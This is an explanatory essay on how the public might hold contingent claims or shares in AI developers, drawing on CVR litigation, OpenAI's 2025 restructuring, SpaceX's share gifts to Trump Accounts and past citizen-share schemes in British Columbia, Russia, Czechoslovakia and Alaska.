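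The FDA approved ozanimod in March 2020 and ide-cel five days before its deadline. But it approved liso-cel on 5 February 2021, 36 days late, so the holders got nothing instead of about $6.4 billion.

The agreement required Bristol-Myers to make "Diligent Efforts", defined as the effort and resources the company would normally use for a similar product. The company could consider profitability and other relevant factors. According to BioSpace's *Celgene Shareholders Hit BMS with Fresh Lawsuit for Allegedly Dodging CVR Payments*, the CVR trustee, UMB Bank, alleges that Bristol-Myers deliberately slowed liso-cel down.

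Bristol Myers Squibb has a plausible defence. Its *Statement on Status of Liso-cel Application and Contingent Value Rights* (2021) called the drug a top priority. It said that the FDA didn't inspect an outside supplier's factory until early December, and that the company and the supplier answered the inspectors' observations within eight days. The pandemic had also delayed inspections.

Bristol-Myers still had far more money to gain than to lose from a delay. Liso-cel's sales in all of 2021 were only about $87 million, so five weeks of sales were tiny compared with $6.4 billion. This doesn't show that Bristol-Myers delayed on purpose, but a company in that position has very little reason to hurry, and outsiders will find it hard to tell a slow process from a deliberate delay.

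### Five years of litigation

UMB sued in June 2021. Under the agreement, only the trustee can bring such a suit. Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Jesse Furman, rejected a former Celgene shareholder's claim because the shareholder had no right to enforce the contract himself.

Much of the litigation has been about whether UMB was really the trustee. One of the largest CVR investors had complained that the original trustee, Equiniti, was affiliated with Bristol-Myers. In December 2020, investors who owned most of the CVRs signed papers to replace Equiniti with UMB, and Bristol-Myers announced the change. Nearly two and a half years into the lawsuit, the company argued that the change was invalid. Only registered holders could replace the trustee, but the investors owned their CVRs through brokers, and the register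 listed almost all of them under Cede & Co., the nominee of the American securities depository.

Furman accepted this argument in September 2024 and dismissed the case. He wrote that a properly appointed trustee could file again (Claims Journal, 2024). UMB got its appointment confirmed and filed a second suit that November, raising its estimate of the claim to $6.7 billion (Claims Journal, *Bristol Myers Faces Renewed, $6.7B Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug*, 2024).

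Furman let the main contract claim in the second suit go ahead in December 2025. Stempel (2025), in *Bristol Myers must face $6.7 billion lawsuit over delayed cancer drug*, reports that Furman also left a jury to decide whether Bristol-Myers acted in bad faith when it removed the CVRs from the New York Stock Exchange. According to notices on UMB Bank's *Holders of Contingent Value Rights*, the company asked Furman to reconsider, and he refused.

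On 13 August 2026 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the first suit as well. *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026) held that the company couldn't challenge UMB's appointment after knowingly accepting it. Equiniti had told Bristol-Myers in writing that none of the investors who signed were registered holders. More than five years after the missed deadline, no court has decided whether Bristol-Myers made diligent efforts.

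These CVR holders included professional investors who could hire good lawyers. A public fund would need similar resources, and its agreement should let the people who really own the claim replace a trustee without going through a depository.

### Sanofi and Genzyme

The French drug company Sanofi bought the American company Genzyme in 2011. For each share, it gave $74 and a CVR that could pay up to $14. Payments on all the CVRs could have reached about $4 billion. Sanofi owed $1 of the $14 if the FDA approved Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug, by 31 March 2014, and most of the rest depended on the drug's sales. Unlike the Celgene CVR, this one had separate payments, so missing one target didn't cancel the others.

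The FDA approved Lemtrada in November 2014, more than seven months late, and sales were disappointing. The CVR trustee, which was also UMB Bank, sued Sanofi, alleging that it had failed to make diligent efforts. In 2019 Sanofi agreed to pay $315 million, less than a tenth of the maximum. The settlement may have been reasonable, since the drug might have sold poorly whatever Sanofi did. But the holders had taken on both the risk that the drug would fail and the risk that they couldn't show whose fault it was.

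### Triggers the payer controls

A profit target for an AI developer would be even easier to miss deliberately than a drug approval. Suppose the example company owes the public $40 billion if its 2035 profit exceeds $300 billion, and it expects to earn $310 billion. It could delay contracts worth $11 billion in profit from December to January. At 5% interest, the delay would cost the company about $46 million and save it $40 billion.

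A duty to make reasonable efforts helps only if the contract defines it well. Gibson Dunn describes cases that show this. In *Himawan v. Cephalon*, the contract let the buyer have "due regard to cost", which helped the buyer defeat the claim. In *SRS v. Alexion*, the contract used an objective standard, so the buyer couldn't justify ending a drug programme by pointing to savings from its own merger.

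Of the 19 CVR agreements Gibson Dunn studied, ten require the buyer to make efforts that meet an objective standard and to ignore the CVR payment when deciding what to do. Three impose no duty to make efforts. Some contracts only forbid a company from acting with the primary purpose of avoiding payment, which is very hard to prove when the company can name a legitimate purpose for the same decision.

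A precise trigger can also go out of date. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis* (2026), payments for a surgical robot depended on a particular kind of FDA clearance. The FDA required a different route, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that the sellers had accepted this risk, although it upheld a separate fraud verdict in their favour. A CVR tied to one AI benchmark could fail in the same way if people stopped using it.

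Tying the public's payment to the release of a particular model would also be unwise. The developer would have a financial reason to delay the release, and the public's representatives would have one to demand it, even if the model was dangerous. A trigger based on the company's total value, including everything it has distributed or moved to affiliates, would interfere less with safety decisions.

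A late event should also reduce the payment rather than cancel it. If the Celgene agreement had deducted 2% for each full or partial month of delay, being 36 days late would have cost the holders about $0.26 billion instead of $6.4 billion. That would have left Bristol-Myers with much less to gain from a delay and the holders with much less reason to sue.

Someone still has to decide whether the event happened. Bloomberg Government's *Bristol-Myers’ $450 Million Earnout Pay Fight Sent to Arbitrator* (2025) describes a dispute over another Bristol-Myers purchase in which a court had to decide whether the contract provided for an arbitrator or an expert. A public fund should specify at the start which of the two it will use, and choose someone the developer can't appoint or dismiss alone.

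### How escrow works

In an escrow, the example company could issue 20 million shares today and deliver them to an independent agent, usually a bank. The agreement would set the conditions under which the agent delivers the shares to the public fund or returns them to the company for cancellation. If the condition for delivery were the same $8,000 share price, the fund would still receive nothing at $7,990. But the company couldn't block the transfer as Getty did, simply by refusing to issue shares.

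The agreement has to specify who votes the shares while they are in escrow. If the agent follows the controlling owner's wishes, the escrow gives that owner 20 million extra votes. The agent could instead vote as the fund directs, or in the same proportions as the other outside shareholders. The agent should normally hold any dividends along with the shares. If the board paid a dividend of $10 a share, the agent would hold $200 million for the eventual recipient of the shares.

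Escrow solves part of the problem with splits and spin-offs. After a ten-for-one split, the agent would hold 200 million shares, and after a spin-off it would also hold shares in the new company. The parties would still need to adjust the release condition. If the owner bought out all the shareholders at $5,000 a share before any split, the agent would receive $100 billion in cash, and the agreement would have to specify whether the money went to the fund or back to the owner.

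Escrow also gives some protection if the escrow agent or a founder goes bankrupt. If the agent keeps the shares in a separate account, the agent's creditors shouldn't be able to take them. If a founder has put his own shares in escrow, American bankruptcy courts generally let his creditors reach only his remaining interest, such as his right to get the shares back if the condition fails. Escrow does little if the developer goes bankrupt, because its shares rank behind all its debts, even in escrow.

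The greatest danger is that the two signatories agree to cancel the arrangement. Escrow agreements usually tell the agent to follow joint written instructions and protect it from liability when it does. Suppose the developer gains influence over the public fund, and the fund's new managers sign an instruction to return the shares. The agent would normally obey, and the public could lose $160 billion without a court hearing.

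The Celgene CVR agreement has a better rule. The company and the trustee can make changes that don't harm the holders, but a majority of the holders must approve any that do. With a public holder, the contract could require a court to approve any release to the developer and allow an outside body to object. The agent could also be a trustee, with a legal duty to protect the beneficiaries rather than just follow instructions.

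Shares can be held in escrow without making their release depend on the company's success. A company that has announced a gift for next year could give the shares to an agent now, with an irrevocable instruction to deliver them on a fixed date. SpaceX and Musk could do this with the shares they have promised to children. It would be especially useful for Musk's matching shares, which are due six months after SpaceX's.

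### Reserved shares and issued shares

Companies that plan to give stock to charity often reserve shares without issuing them. This is common among technology companies that join Pledge 1%, a campaign that asks companies to commit 1% of their equity, profit, products or staff time. The communications software company Twilio, for example, reserved about 1% of its stock for charitable work before its 2016 listing and has issued it gradually since.

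A board usually reserves shares by passing a resolution to keep some of the company's authorised but unissued shares for a particular use. Nobody owns these shares, so they have no votes, and no charity receives anything if the company pays a dividend or someone buys the company. If the example company issued 10 million reserved shares today, they would be worth about $8 billion. But a later board could usually cancel the reserve with another resolution, unless the company had also signed a contract with a charity.

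eBay issued its shares instead. In June 1998, three months before its listing, it gave 107,250 shares to a fund at a community foundation in Silicon Valley. They were worth about $1.9 million at the offering price of $18, and about $5 million by the end of the first day of trading. This was well under 1% of eBay, so a company that reserves 1% appears more generous. But eBay couldn't take its shares back, and the charity gained from the rise in the share price without relying on a later board to honour the plan.

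A company can have legitimate reasons to reserve shares, such as spreading the accounting expense over several years and seeing how a charity uses the first gifts before making more. A binding schedule would keep most of these advantages. The company could issue all the shares to an escrow agent at the start and have the agent deliver a tenth each year.

### Making a contingent security harder to defeat

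The public's representatives should first decide who gets the shares or money by default. With an ordinary warrant or CVR, the public must show that the trigger occurred, and the developer keeps the money during any dispute. An escrow could reverse this by having the agent deliver the shares after 15 years unless the developer proved to a court that the company's value had stayed below the threshold. Delaying the case would then delay the return of the developer's own shares.

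The public also needs information before the test date. Most of the agreements in Gibson Dunn's survey require the company to keep records, but few give holders an independent audit. The fund should be able to send in auditors every year, not just after the company announces that it owes nothing.

The holder must be able to sue without organising millions of people. In Gibson Dunn's survey, the most common rule is that holders of 40% of the CVRs must act together. If 330 million Americans each had one CVR, 132 million of them would have to join. A public fund holding all the CVRs could meet the threshold alone.

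Stronger terms make the security more expensive for the developer, which may offer fewer shares in return. The public can still be better off if it is much more likely to receive those shares.

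## What did OpenAI's nonprofit receive for its claim on future profits?

OpenAI's nonprofit used to have a claim on nearly all the profit the company would make if it became extremely successful. In October 2025 it exchanged that claim for ordinary shares and a warrant. This is the clearest real case of a charity trading a claim on future profits for ownership now.

The nonprofit's board agreed to new terms for the claim long before any large payment was likely to fall due, while the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan. OpenAI owed nothing yet, so it did not default. The new terms converted part of the claim into property that the nonprofit now owns and gave the rest to the other owners.

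### The profit caps of 2019

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The subsidiary capped investors' returns at a multiple of what they had put in. The cap for the first investors was 100 times, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains.

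This was more generous to the public than the Windfall Clause, which would take at most half of the profit in its highest band. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

But the nonprofit would get very little until the investors had received everything they were entitled to. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three outside advocates, puts its ordinary stake at about 2%, based on press reports from 2023.

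OpenAI never published the full details of the caps, and it may have loosened them before it abolished them. The Economist reported in 2023 that the company had agreed to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them about every four years.

### What the nonprofit received

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. The investors' capped rights became ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%.

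The Foundation also holds special Class N shares, which let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them at any time. This gives it more control over the board than an ordinary holder of 26% would have.

The OpenAI Foundation's accounts treated its claim on future profits very differently from the shares it later held. At the end of 2024, the Foundation had net assets of about $14 million, according to its annual tax return, *Form 990*, so the accounts had evidently put almost no value on the profit claim. A year later, it reported $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. No other American charity has as many assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

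The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. In the eight months to December 2026, it approved another $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. It has committed a total of $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the announcement by the chair of OpenAI's board, gave no timetable.

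### The secret terms of the warrant

The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI says the number of shares grows as the price rises further above that target. If that number starts near zero, there is no sudden jump in shares at the target that would give the other owners a reason to hold the price down.

OpenAI's public description of the warrant doesn't give the number of shares or a formula. It also doesn't explain how the warrant would adjust for a share split or a spin-off, or what the Foundation would get if someone bought the company before 2040. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) says investors can't model their own dilution without the share count.

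A listing prospectus would probably reveal these terms, but OpenAI has only filed a confidential draft with the SEC. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* says the company must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. In December 2026, OpenAI planned to list in 2027 but had not set a date, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

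The tax filing would fit a warrant over roughly a tenth to a fifth of the company, though the real terms may be quite different. This estimate assumes that the $26.8 billion in "rights" is the warrant, and that it works like an ordinary option to buy shares at ten times their October 2025 price. It uses the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to value an option, with an interest rate of 4.5%. If the share price typically varies by 60% a year, the warrant would have to cover shares equal to about 9% of the company to be worth $26.8 billion. If the price varies by only 40% a year, the figure is about 21%.

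### Comparing the old claim with the new one

If the company's owners eventually receive a total of *V*, and the caps add up to *C*, the two claims are worth:

old claim = *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is below *C*

new claim = 26% of *V*, plus whatever the warrant adds

The result depends heavily on *C*. The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated it at about $272 billion in 2024, but OpenAI raised more money after that. If the caps also grew by 20% a year, $272 billion would become about $4.2 trillion by 2040. The table therefore uses both $272 billion and $4 trillion. It leaves out the nonprofit's old 2% stake, the timing of payments and any shares sold since October 2025. It also assumes that the warrant covers 10% to 20% of the company.

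| Company value | Old claim, caps of $272 billion | Old claim, caps of $4 trillion | 26% stake alone | Stake and warrant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | $0.73 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19.73 trillion | $16 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $6.2 to $7 trillion |

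At $20 trillion, the nonprofit has given up most of its claim under either assumption. At $5 trillion, whether it lost value depends on the caps. The 26% stake is worth more than the old claim whenever *V* is less than *C*/0.74, which is about $370 billion with the lower caps and $5.4 trillion with the higher ones. The Foundation therefore gained from the exchange if OpenAI is a moderate success, and lost if it becomes the kind of company the caps were designed for.

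### Did the nonprofit give up too much?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the nonprofit gave up far too much. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he estimates its loss at more than $250 billion and perhaps more than $500 billion. He argues that most of OpenAI's potential profit lies in scenarios where its profits exceed $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit would have received nearly all of that money.

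Suppose OpenAI was worth $500 billion in 2025 because it had a 10% chance of becoming worth $5 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing. With caps of $272 billion, the nonprofit's old claim was worth 10% of $4.73 trillion, or $473 billion. The Foundation got a stake worth $130 billion, and in this example the warrant adds nothing.

Levine's figure supports Mowshowitz even without such extreme outcomes. If the capped owners could take at most $272 billion from a company worth $500 billion on average, the nonprofit's claim was worth at least $228 billion. Two months after the exchange, the Foundation valued its stake and other rights to shares at only $167 billion.

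If the caps were $4 trillion, though, the old claim in the same example was worth 10% of $1 trillion, or $100 billion, and the Foundation gained from the exchange. OpenAI could settle much of this argument by publishing the caps.

OpenAI's main reply is that the stake and the warrant position the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the Foundation could be the largest single beneficiary while most of the gains went to others. Microsoft started with 27% and the Foundation with 26%, so if neither bought or sold other shares, a warrant for slightly more than 1% of the existing shares would be enough for the Foundation to overtake Microsoft.

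A better defence is that OpenAI needed capital, and investors don't like caps on their returns. Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but points out that this was no reason to lift the caps on earlier investments. He also doubts that the earlier investors would have demanded refunds, since their shares had risen so much in value. This seems right, although the nonprofit may have needed their cooperation for other parts of the deal.

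The nonprofit also had to consider whether a dominant OpenAI would have honoured the caps at all. In the example with caps of $272 billion, the Foundation's shares are worth $117 billion if they have a 90% chance of surviving intact. That is better than the old claim if the chance of OpenAI honouring the caps was below about 25%. Nobody can know that chance, but how easily the caps were removed suggests it wasn't very high. Mowshowitz himself has "no expectation that these warrants would get honored", which is an argument for taking more shares and a smaller warrant.

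### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI couldn't safely restructure over their objections. California had dealt with a similar case in the 1990s, when the health insurer Blue Cross of California moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary. Blue Cross gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to The Markup (2025).

OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit without control. Press reports the following month put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates was between 9% and 19% of the company. OpenAI changed the plan after the two attorneys general intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). Their review clearly helped the nonprofit keep control,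 but it is less clear how much the review raised its percentage stake.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions in detail. While the Foundation holds its Class N shares, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- change the company's mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- amend the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N shares, even through a merger.

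The approval right over a sale should also let the Foundation block most cash-out mergers, which is a protection that few minority holders have.

Other conditions concern safety. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. Delaware obtained similar terms. Mowshowitz, who is scathing about the financial terms, thinks these provisions are fairly good if people uphold them.

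The memorandum does much less to protect the Foundation's money. No clause keeps the stake at 26% or guarantees the warrant, and the list of approvals doesn't cover selling ordinary shares to investors. In agreeing not to object, the attorney general relied partly on information from OpenAI that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

### Who can enforce the conditions

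Only the nonprofit and the California attorney general are parties to the memorandum. Either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum gives ordinary citizens no right to sue. The parties can also end the memorandum by written consent, so a future attorney general could agree to release OpenAI from all of it.

The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in its Class N rights. The notice rule doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so blocking a change would require persuading a court that the Foundation's directors were breaking their duties. The rule doesn't list a sale of the Foundation's ordinary shares.

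Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, can also sue if the directors neglect the nonprofit's mission, and she has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, but SmartAsset reports that a California jury dismissed the case in May 2026 because he had brought it too late.

It is doubtful whether the Foundation is independent enough of OpenAI Group to defend its own rights. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The memorandum required one of the others to leave that board within a year. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business.

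This overlap matters more than any single clause, because the Foundation's board decides whether to keep the Class N shares. The board that approved the exchange of the profit claim was unanimous and had advice from independent financial advisers. But if OpenAI later wanted the Foundation to give up its Class N shares or settle the warrant cheaply, much the same people might be on both sides of the negotiation. Two boards with no members in common would protect the public better, as would a rule that a court must approve any surrender of the Foundation's rights.

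### How much the Foundation owns now

OpenAI's page gives the Foundation's 26% stake only as of the closing in October 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, so it was valued at $730 billion before the new money. If all of that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake fell to 26% × 730/852, or about 22.3%.

In November the company began another funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports a first instalment of $11 billion, while Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* cites CNBC for a figure of $15 billion. If the figure is $15 billion, the Foundation would now own about 22.0% of the company.

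That smaller percentage is worth about $275 billion, more than double what the Foundation's stake was worth in October 2025 ($130 billion). If the Foundation had been topped up to stay at 26%, its stake would be worth $325 billion, at the other owners' expense.

The Foundation's stake will probably keep falling. NTV reports a forecast that OpenAI will use up $40 billion of cash in 2027. If OpenAI raised all of that by selling shares at the current valuation, the Foundation's stake would fall to about 21.3%. OpenAI also gave staff $2.6 billion of stock in the third quarter of 2026.

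Dilution also weakens the Foundation's hold on the board, because shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. When the Foundation owned 26%, removing a director against its wishes required the support of about 90% of the other shares. At 22%, it requires about 85%. Other shareholders can't use this power to remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

The warrant's target has also become harder to reach, because it is a share price rather than a total value. In October 2025, a tenfold rise in the share price would have made OpenAI worth about $5 trillion. There are now roughly 18% more shares, so the company must be worth about $5.9 trillion before the Foundation receives anything from the warrant.

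## What happens when citizens hold the shares themselves?

The OpenAI Foundation's directors decide what happens to its shares. SpaceX plans to give shares to individual children instead, so no charity's board could sell them or bargain them away. But tens of millions of children would each own one or two shares, and someone would have to look after their interests.

### What SpaceX has promised

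SpaceX's group includes xAI, which develops the Grok models. Pointer reports that on 25 November 2026 SpaceX promised to give every "currently active" Trump Account a new Class A share in December, and that Musk promised to add a matching share of his own in June 2027, when his lock-up expires. (A lock-up is a period after a listing in which insiders can't sell.) SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband have separately promised more than 2 million shares, mostly to children aged 11 to 17 in poorer areas.

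Children had received none of these shares by November 30, when *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) still described SpaceX's and Musk's gifts as future ones.

BOL News reports that there are about 70 million Trump Accounts and that SpaceX's shares closed at $127.44, so one share for each account would be worth about $8.9 billion in total. SpaceX has roughly 13 billion shares, so the children would own about 0.5% of the company, or 1.1% after Musk's contribution. They would have only about 0.2% of the votes, because most of Musk's shares carry ten votes each.

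Each child's two shares would be worth about $255. If SpaceX became 20 times as valuable without issuing more shares, it would be worth about $33 trillion and each child would have about $5,100. That would be useful to an 18-year-old, but it wouldn't replace a lost wage. The price could also fall. *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts* (Hoffman, 2026) reports a share price of $165 on the day in July when Shotwell announced her gift. By late November, the price had dropped 23%.

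All of this assumes that every account counts as active. The Treasury opened about 60 million of the 70 million accounts automatically in October, and a parent or guardian has to claim each one before managing it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Free SpaceX Shares* points out that SpaceX hasn't said whether unclaimed accounts qualify. If only the 10 million accounts that parents set up themselves qualify, the gift would shrink to about $1.3 billion, or less than 0.1% of SpaceX.

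The children who missed out would probably be poorer than average. Jin Huang, who studies savings programmes at Washington University in St. Louis, told the Los Angeles Times that each extra step lowers participation, particularly among low-income families.

### The rules on donated stock

Trump Accounts could originally hold only broad index funds. On 30 September 2026 the Treasury issued temporary rules that also let them hold donated shares. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Temporary Regulations On Trump Accounts And Contributions* explains that the donor must be a government, a tribal government or a charity, and must sign an agreement with the Treasury. The agreement names a class of at least 5,000 children and the record date that determines who is in it. SpaceX and Musk will therefore probably have to give their shares through a charity.

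The shares must be unrestricted, publicly traded stock in an American company, so OpenAI can't use this route until it goes public. Brad Gerstner, an investor who helped design the programme, has said, "I want everybody to own shares of Nvidia, in Anthropic, in OpenAI", according to Business Today.

Families can't refuse donated stock. It must stay in the account for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first. A share delivered in December 2026 could be sold in December 2031 if the child was five at delivery, or within weeks if the child turned 17 in 2026. The older child would probably be too old for Musk's matching share in June 2027.

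A younger child who sells can't spend the money, because it has to stay in the account and go into index funds. The account becomes an ordinary retirement account in the year the child turns 18. The owner can then make withdrawals, but usually pays income tax on them and, before age 59½, a 10% penalty. The penalty has exceptions for some uses, such as college fees and a first home.

The holding rule has exceptions for takeovers and tender offers, according to Financial Express' *Trump Accounts explained*. These are necessary because nobody can keep shares in a company that no longer exists. But they could also let a controlling owner end the children's stake with a cash-out merger.

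It is unclear who would vote the shares. Robinhood, a brokerage, is the initial trustee, according to Seyfarth's *Targeted Changes Ahead*. Under the rules the IRS proposed in March, the adult in charge of an account can choose between permitted investments and move the account elsewhere, but the listed powers don't include voting. Providers of ordinary retirement accounts usually pass voting papers on to the owner, but an unclaimed account may have no adult to receive them. This hardly matters at SpaceX, where Musk controls the outcome of every vote, but it would matter if children owned 5% of a company without a controlling owner.

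The rules expire in September 2029, more than two years before the five-year holding period would end for a share delivered in December 2026. The Treasury has proposed making the same rules permanent, but it could still change them.

A court might also object to individual stocks in accounts that Congress restricted to index funds. The Treasury answers that no account money buys the donated shares. Jane Ditelberg, a tax strategist at Northern Trust, sees "room for a challenge" (Almazora, 2026, *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test*). If a challenge succeeded, the children would presumably keep the value of their shares but might have to sell them.

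### British Columbia's free shares

British Columbia gave its residents shares they could sell. In the late 1970s its government put forestry, pulp and gas assets into a new company, the British Columbia Resources Investment Corporation. In 1979 each resident could claim five free shares and buy more at C$6 a share.

About two million people, most of the province's population, claimed roughly 10 million free shares. Investors paid about C$487 million for another 81 million shares. The free shares made up only about a tenth of the company, though the government presented it as belonging to everyone.

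The share price rose above C$9 in early 1980. Later that year the company bought Kaiser Resources, a large coal producer. Coal and timber markets then weakened, and by the late 1980s the shares traded at around C$1 or less. A resident who kept five shares instead of selling them at the peak for about C$45 was left with shares worth about C$5 or less.

These shareholders lost their money even though no controlling owner cheated them. Their company made a large purchase at a bad time, and most of them had too little at stake to follow what it was doing. A rule against selling would have left those who sold early worse off.

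### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

From October 1992, Russia issued a privatisation voucher to nearly every citizen, about 144 million people. They could exchange it for shares in a state company, hand it to an investment fund or sell it for cash straight away. Many sold because prices were rising very quickly and they needed money for food.

Russians who sold their privatisation vouchers didn't get much for them. The price reached about $20 near the end of the programme in 1994. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who worked on the programme, calculated that this price valued all of Russian industry at about $12 billion. Buyers had good reason to pay so little, because they couldn't be sure they would ever see a company's profits.

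In most companies, only a minority of the shares were sold for vouchers. Managers and workers usually chose an option that let them buy 51% cheaply, and managers often later bought the workers' shares or controlled the workers' votes. The government then transferred large stakes in some of the best oil and metals companies to a few bankers through rigged auctions.

In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, Black, Kraakman and Tarassova (2000) blame much of what followed on self-dealing. They estimate that the owners of the oil company Yukos skimmed more than 30 cents from each dollar of its revenue in 1996, partly by making its subsidiaries sell oil too cheaply. Citizens who had kept shares in those subsidiaries lost too, so a ban on selling wouldn't have protected them.

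Black and Kraakman helped draft Russia's 1995 company law, which gave small shareholders pre-emptive rights and votes on large deals. Controlling owners evaded or ignored it, and courts seldom stopped them. With Anna Tarassova, they argue that a country should build institutions that can control self-dealing before it privatises its largest companies.

The reformers replied that they had no time. They feared that a Communist government would return and reverse their reforms, and they thought that if they waited for honest courts, the managers already running the companies would strip their assets. This is a serious argument about Russia in 1992, but it applies less well to the United States, which already has working courts and could attach protections to the shares before giving them away.

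In Czechoslovakia, adults could pay 1,035 crowns, about a week's wages, for a booklet of points to bid for shares. About 8.5 million people took part in the first round in 1992, and they placed more than 70% of their points with investment funds. Many did so after Viktor Kožený's Harvard funds, which had no connection to the university, promised to pay at least ten times the price of the booklet.

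A fund with millions of people's points could watch a company closely, which small investors could not do themselves. But small investors could not supervise the funds either, and some managers looted the companies, the funds or both. The word "tunnelling" comes from Czech descriptions of this looting. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court convicted him of fraud in his absence in 2010.

### Alaska Native corporations

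Congress tried the opposite approach with the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971. Alaska Natives gave up their claims to most of the state in return for $962.5 million and about 44 million acres. The land and much of the money went to twelve new regional corporations and about 200 new village corporations. Nearly 80,000 people became shareholders, typically with 100 shares in a regional corporation.

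The Act barred Alaska Natives from selling their shares for 20 years. As the ban's 1991 expiry approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. Congress changed the law in 1988 so that the ban would continue unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. The regional corporations have kept it, and Alaska Natives still control them more than 50 years after the settlement. None of the schemes with saleable shares did nearly as well at keeping control with the group that received them.

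The corporations' financial results were often poor, especially at first. Steve Colt, an economist in Alaska, found that the regional corporations lost about $380 million, most of their original cash, on their business operations between 1973 and 1993. Bering Straits Native Corporation entered bankruptcy proceedings in 1986, and its shareholders couldn't have sold their shares beforehand even if they had seen it coming.

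Dividends have varied widely. Cook Inlet Region paid about $50,000 on every 100 shares in 2000, after very profitable telecommunications investments. Shareholders in other corporations have gone years with little or nothing. The boards decide how much to pay, and a shareholder who disagrees can vote against the directors but can't sell the shares.

The 1971 law reduced this dependence in one way. Regional corporations must share 70% of their revenue from timber and minerals among all twelve, so a corporation without oil receives money from one that has it. The corporations spent about a decade in court over what counted as revenue before settling the question in 1982. A similar rule for an AI developer would need a much better definition of revenue from the start.

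The settlement also gave no shares to children born after it passed. Since 1988 the corporations have been able to issue shares to them, but doing so dilutes existing shareholders' stakes. Arctic Slope Regional Corporation chose to include them, and has grown from about 3,700 shareholders to more than 13,000.

### Should people be allowed to sell?

If a fraction *r* of the remaining holders sell each year, the fraction who still own their shares after *T* years is:

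remaining = (1 − *r*)^*T*

If 10% of the remaining shareholders sold each year, about 21% of citizens would still own their shares after 15 years. If sales were banned for the first five years and then continued at the same rate, about 35% would. A short ban would therefore do fairly little if the developer took 15 years to become dominant.

Selling can be sensible. A family with debts may need $255 today more than a small chance of $5,100 later, and a shareholder who worries about the company may be right. But the first to sell will often be the people with the least savings, who would also struggle most if AI took their jobs. As in a cash-out merger, a fair price doesn't replace the insurance that the shares provided.

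A permanent ban on selling keeps ownership spread out but makes people depend on dividends. Suppose the example company is worth $8,000 billion, and only the public is barred from selling its 50 million shares. If the board pays a $50 billion dividend, the public gets $2.5 billion. If the board instead spends the $50 billion buying back shares at the fair price of $8,000, the private owners get all the cash. The public's stake rises from 5% to about 5.03% and keeps its value on paper, but people can't spend that value.

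If the public's shares can't be sold, the public gets no cash when the company buys back stock. This would be a serious gap, since large American companies now return more money through buybacks than through dividends. It would exist even if every buyback were honest and fairly priced. The public should therefore have a right to matching cash, in proportion to its stake, whenever the company buys back shares.

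Ditelberg notes that the five-year ban on sales also protects donors, because a wave of selling would depress the share price. Musk has more to lose from a lower price than any child who receives shares, so his advice to hold on to them is partly self-interested.

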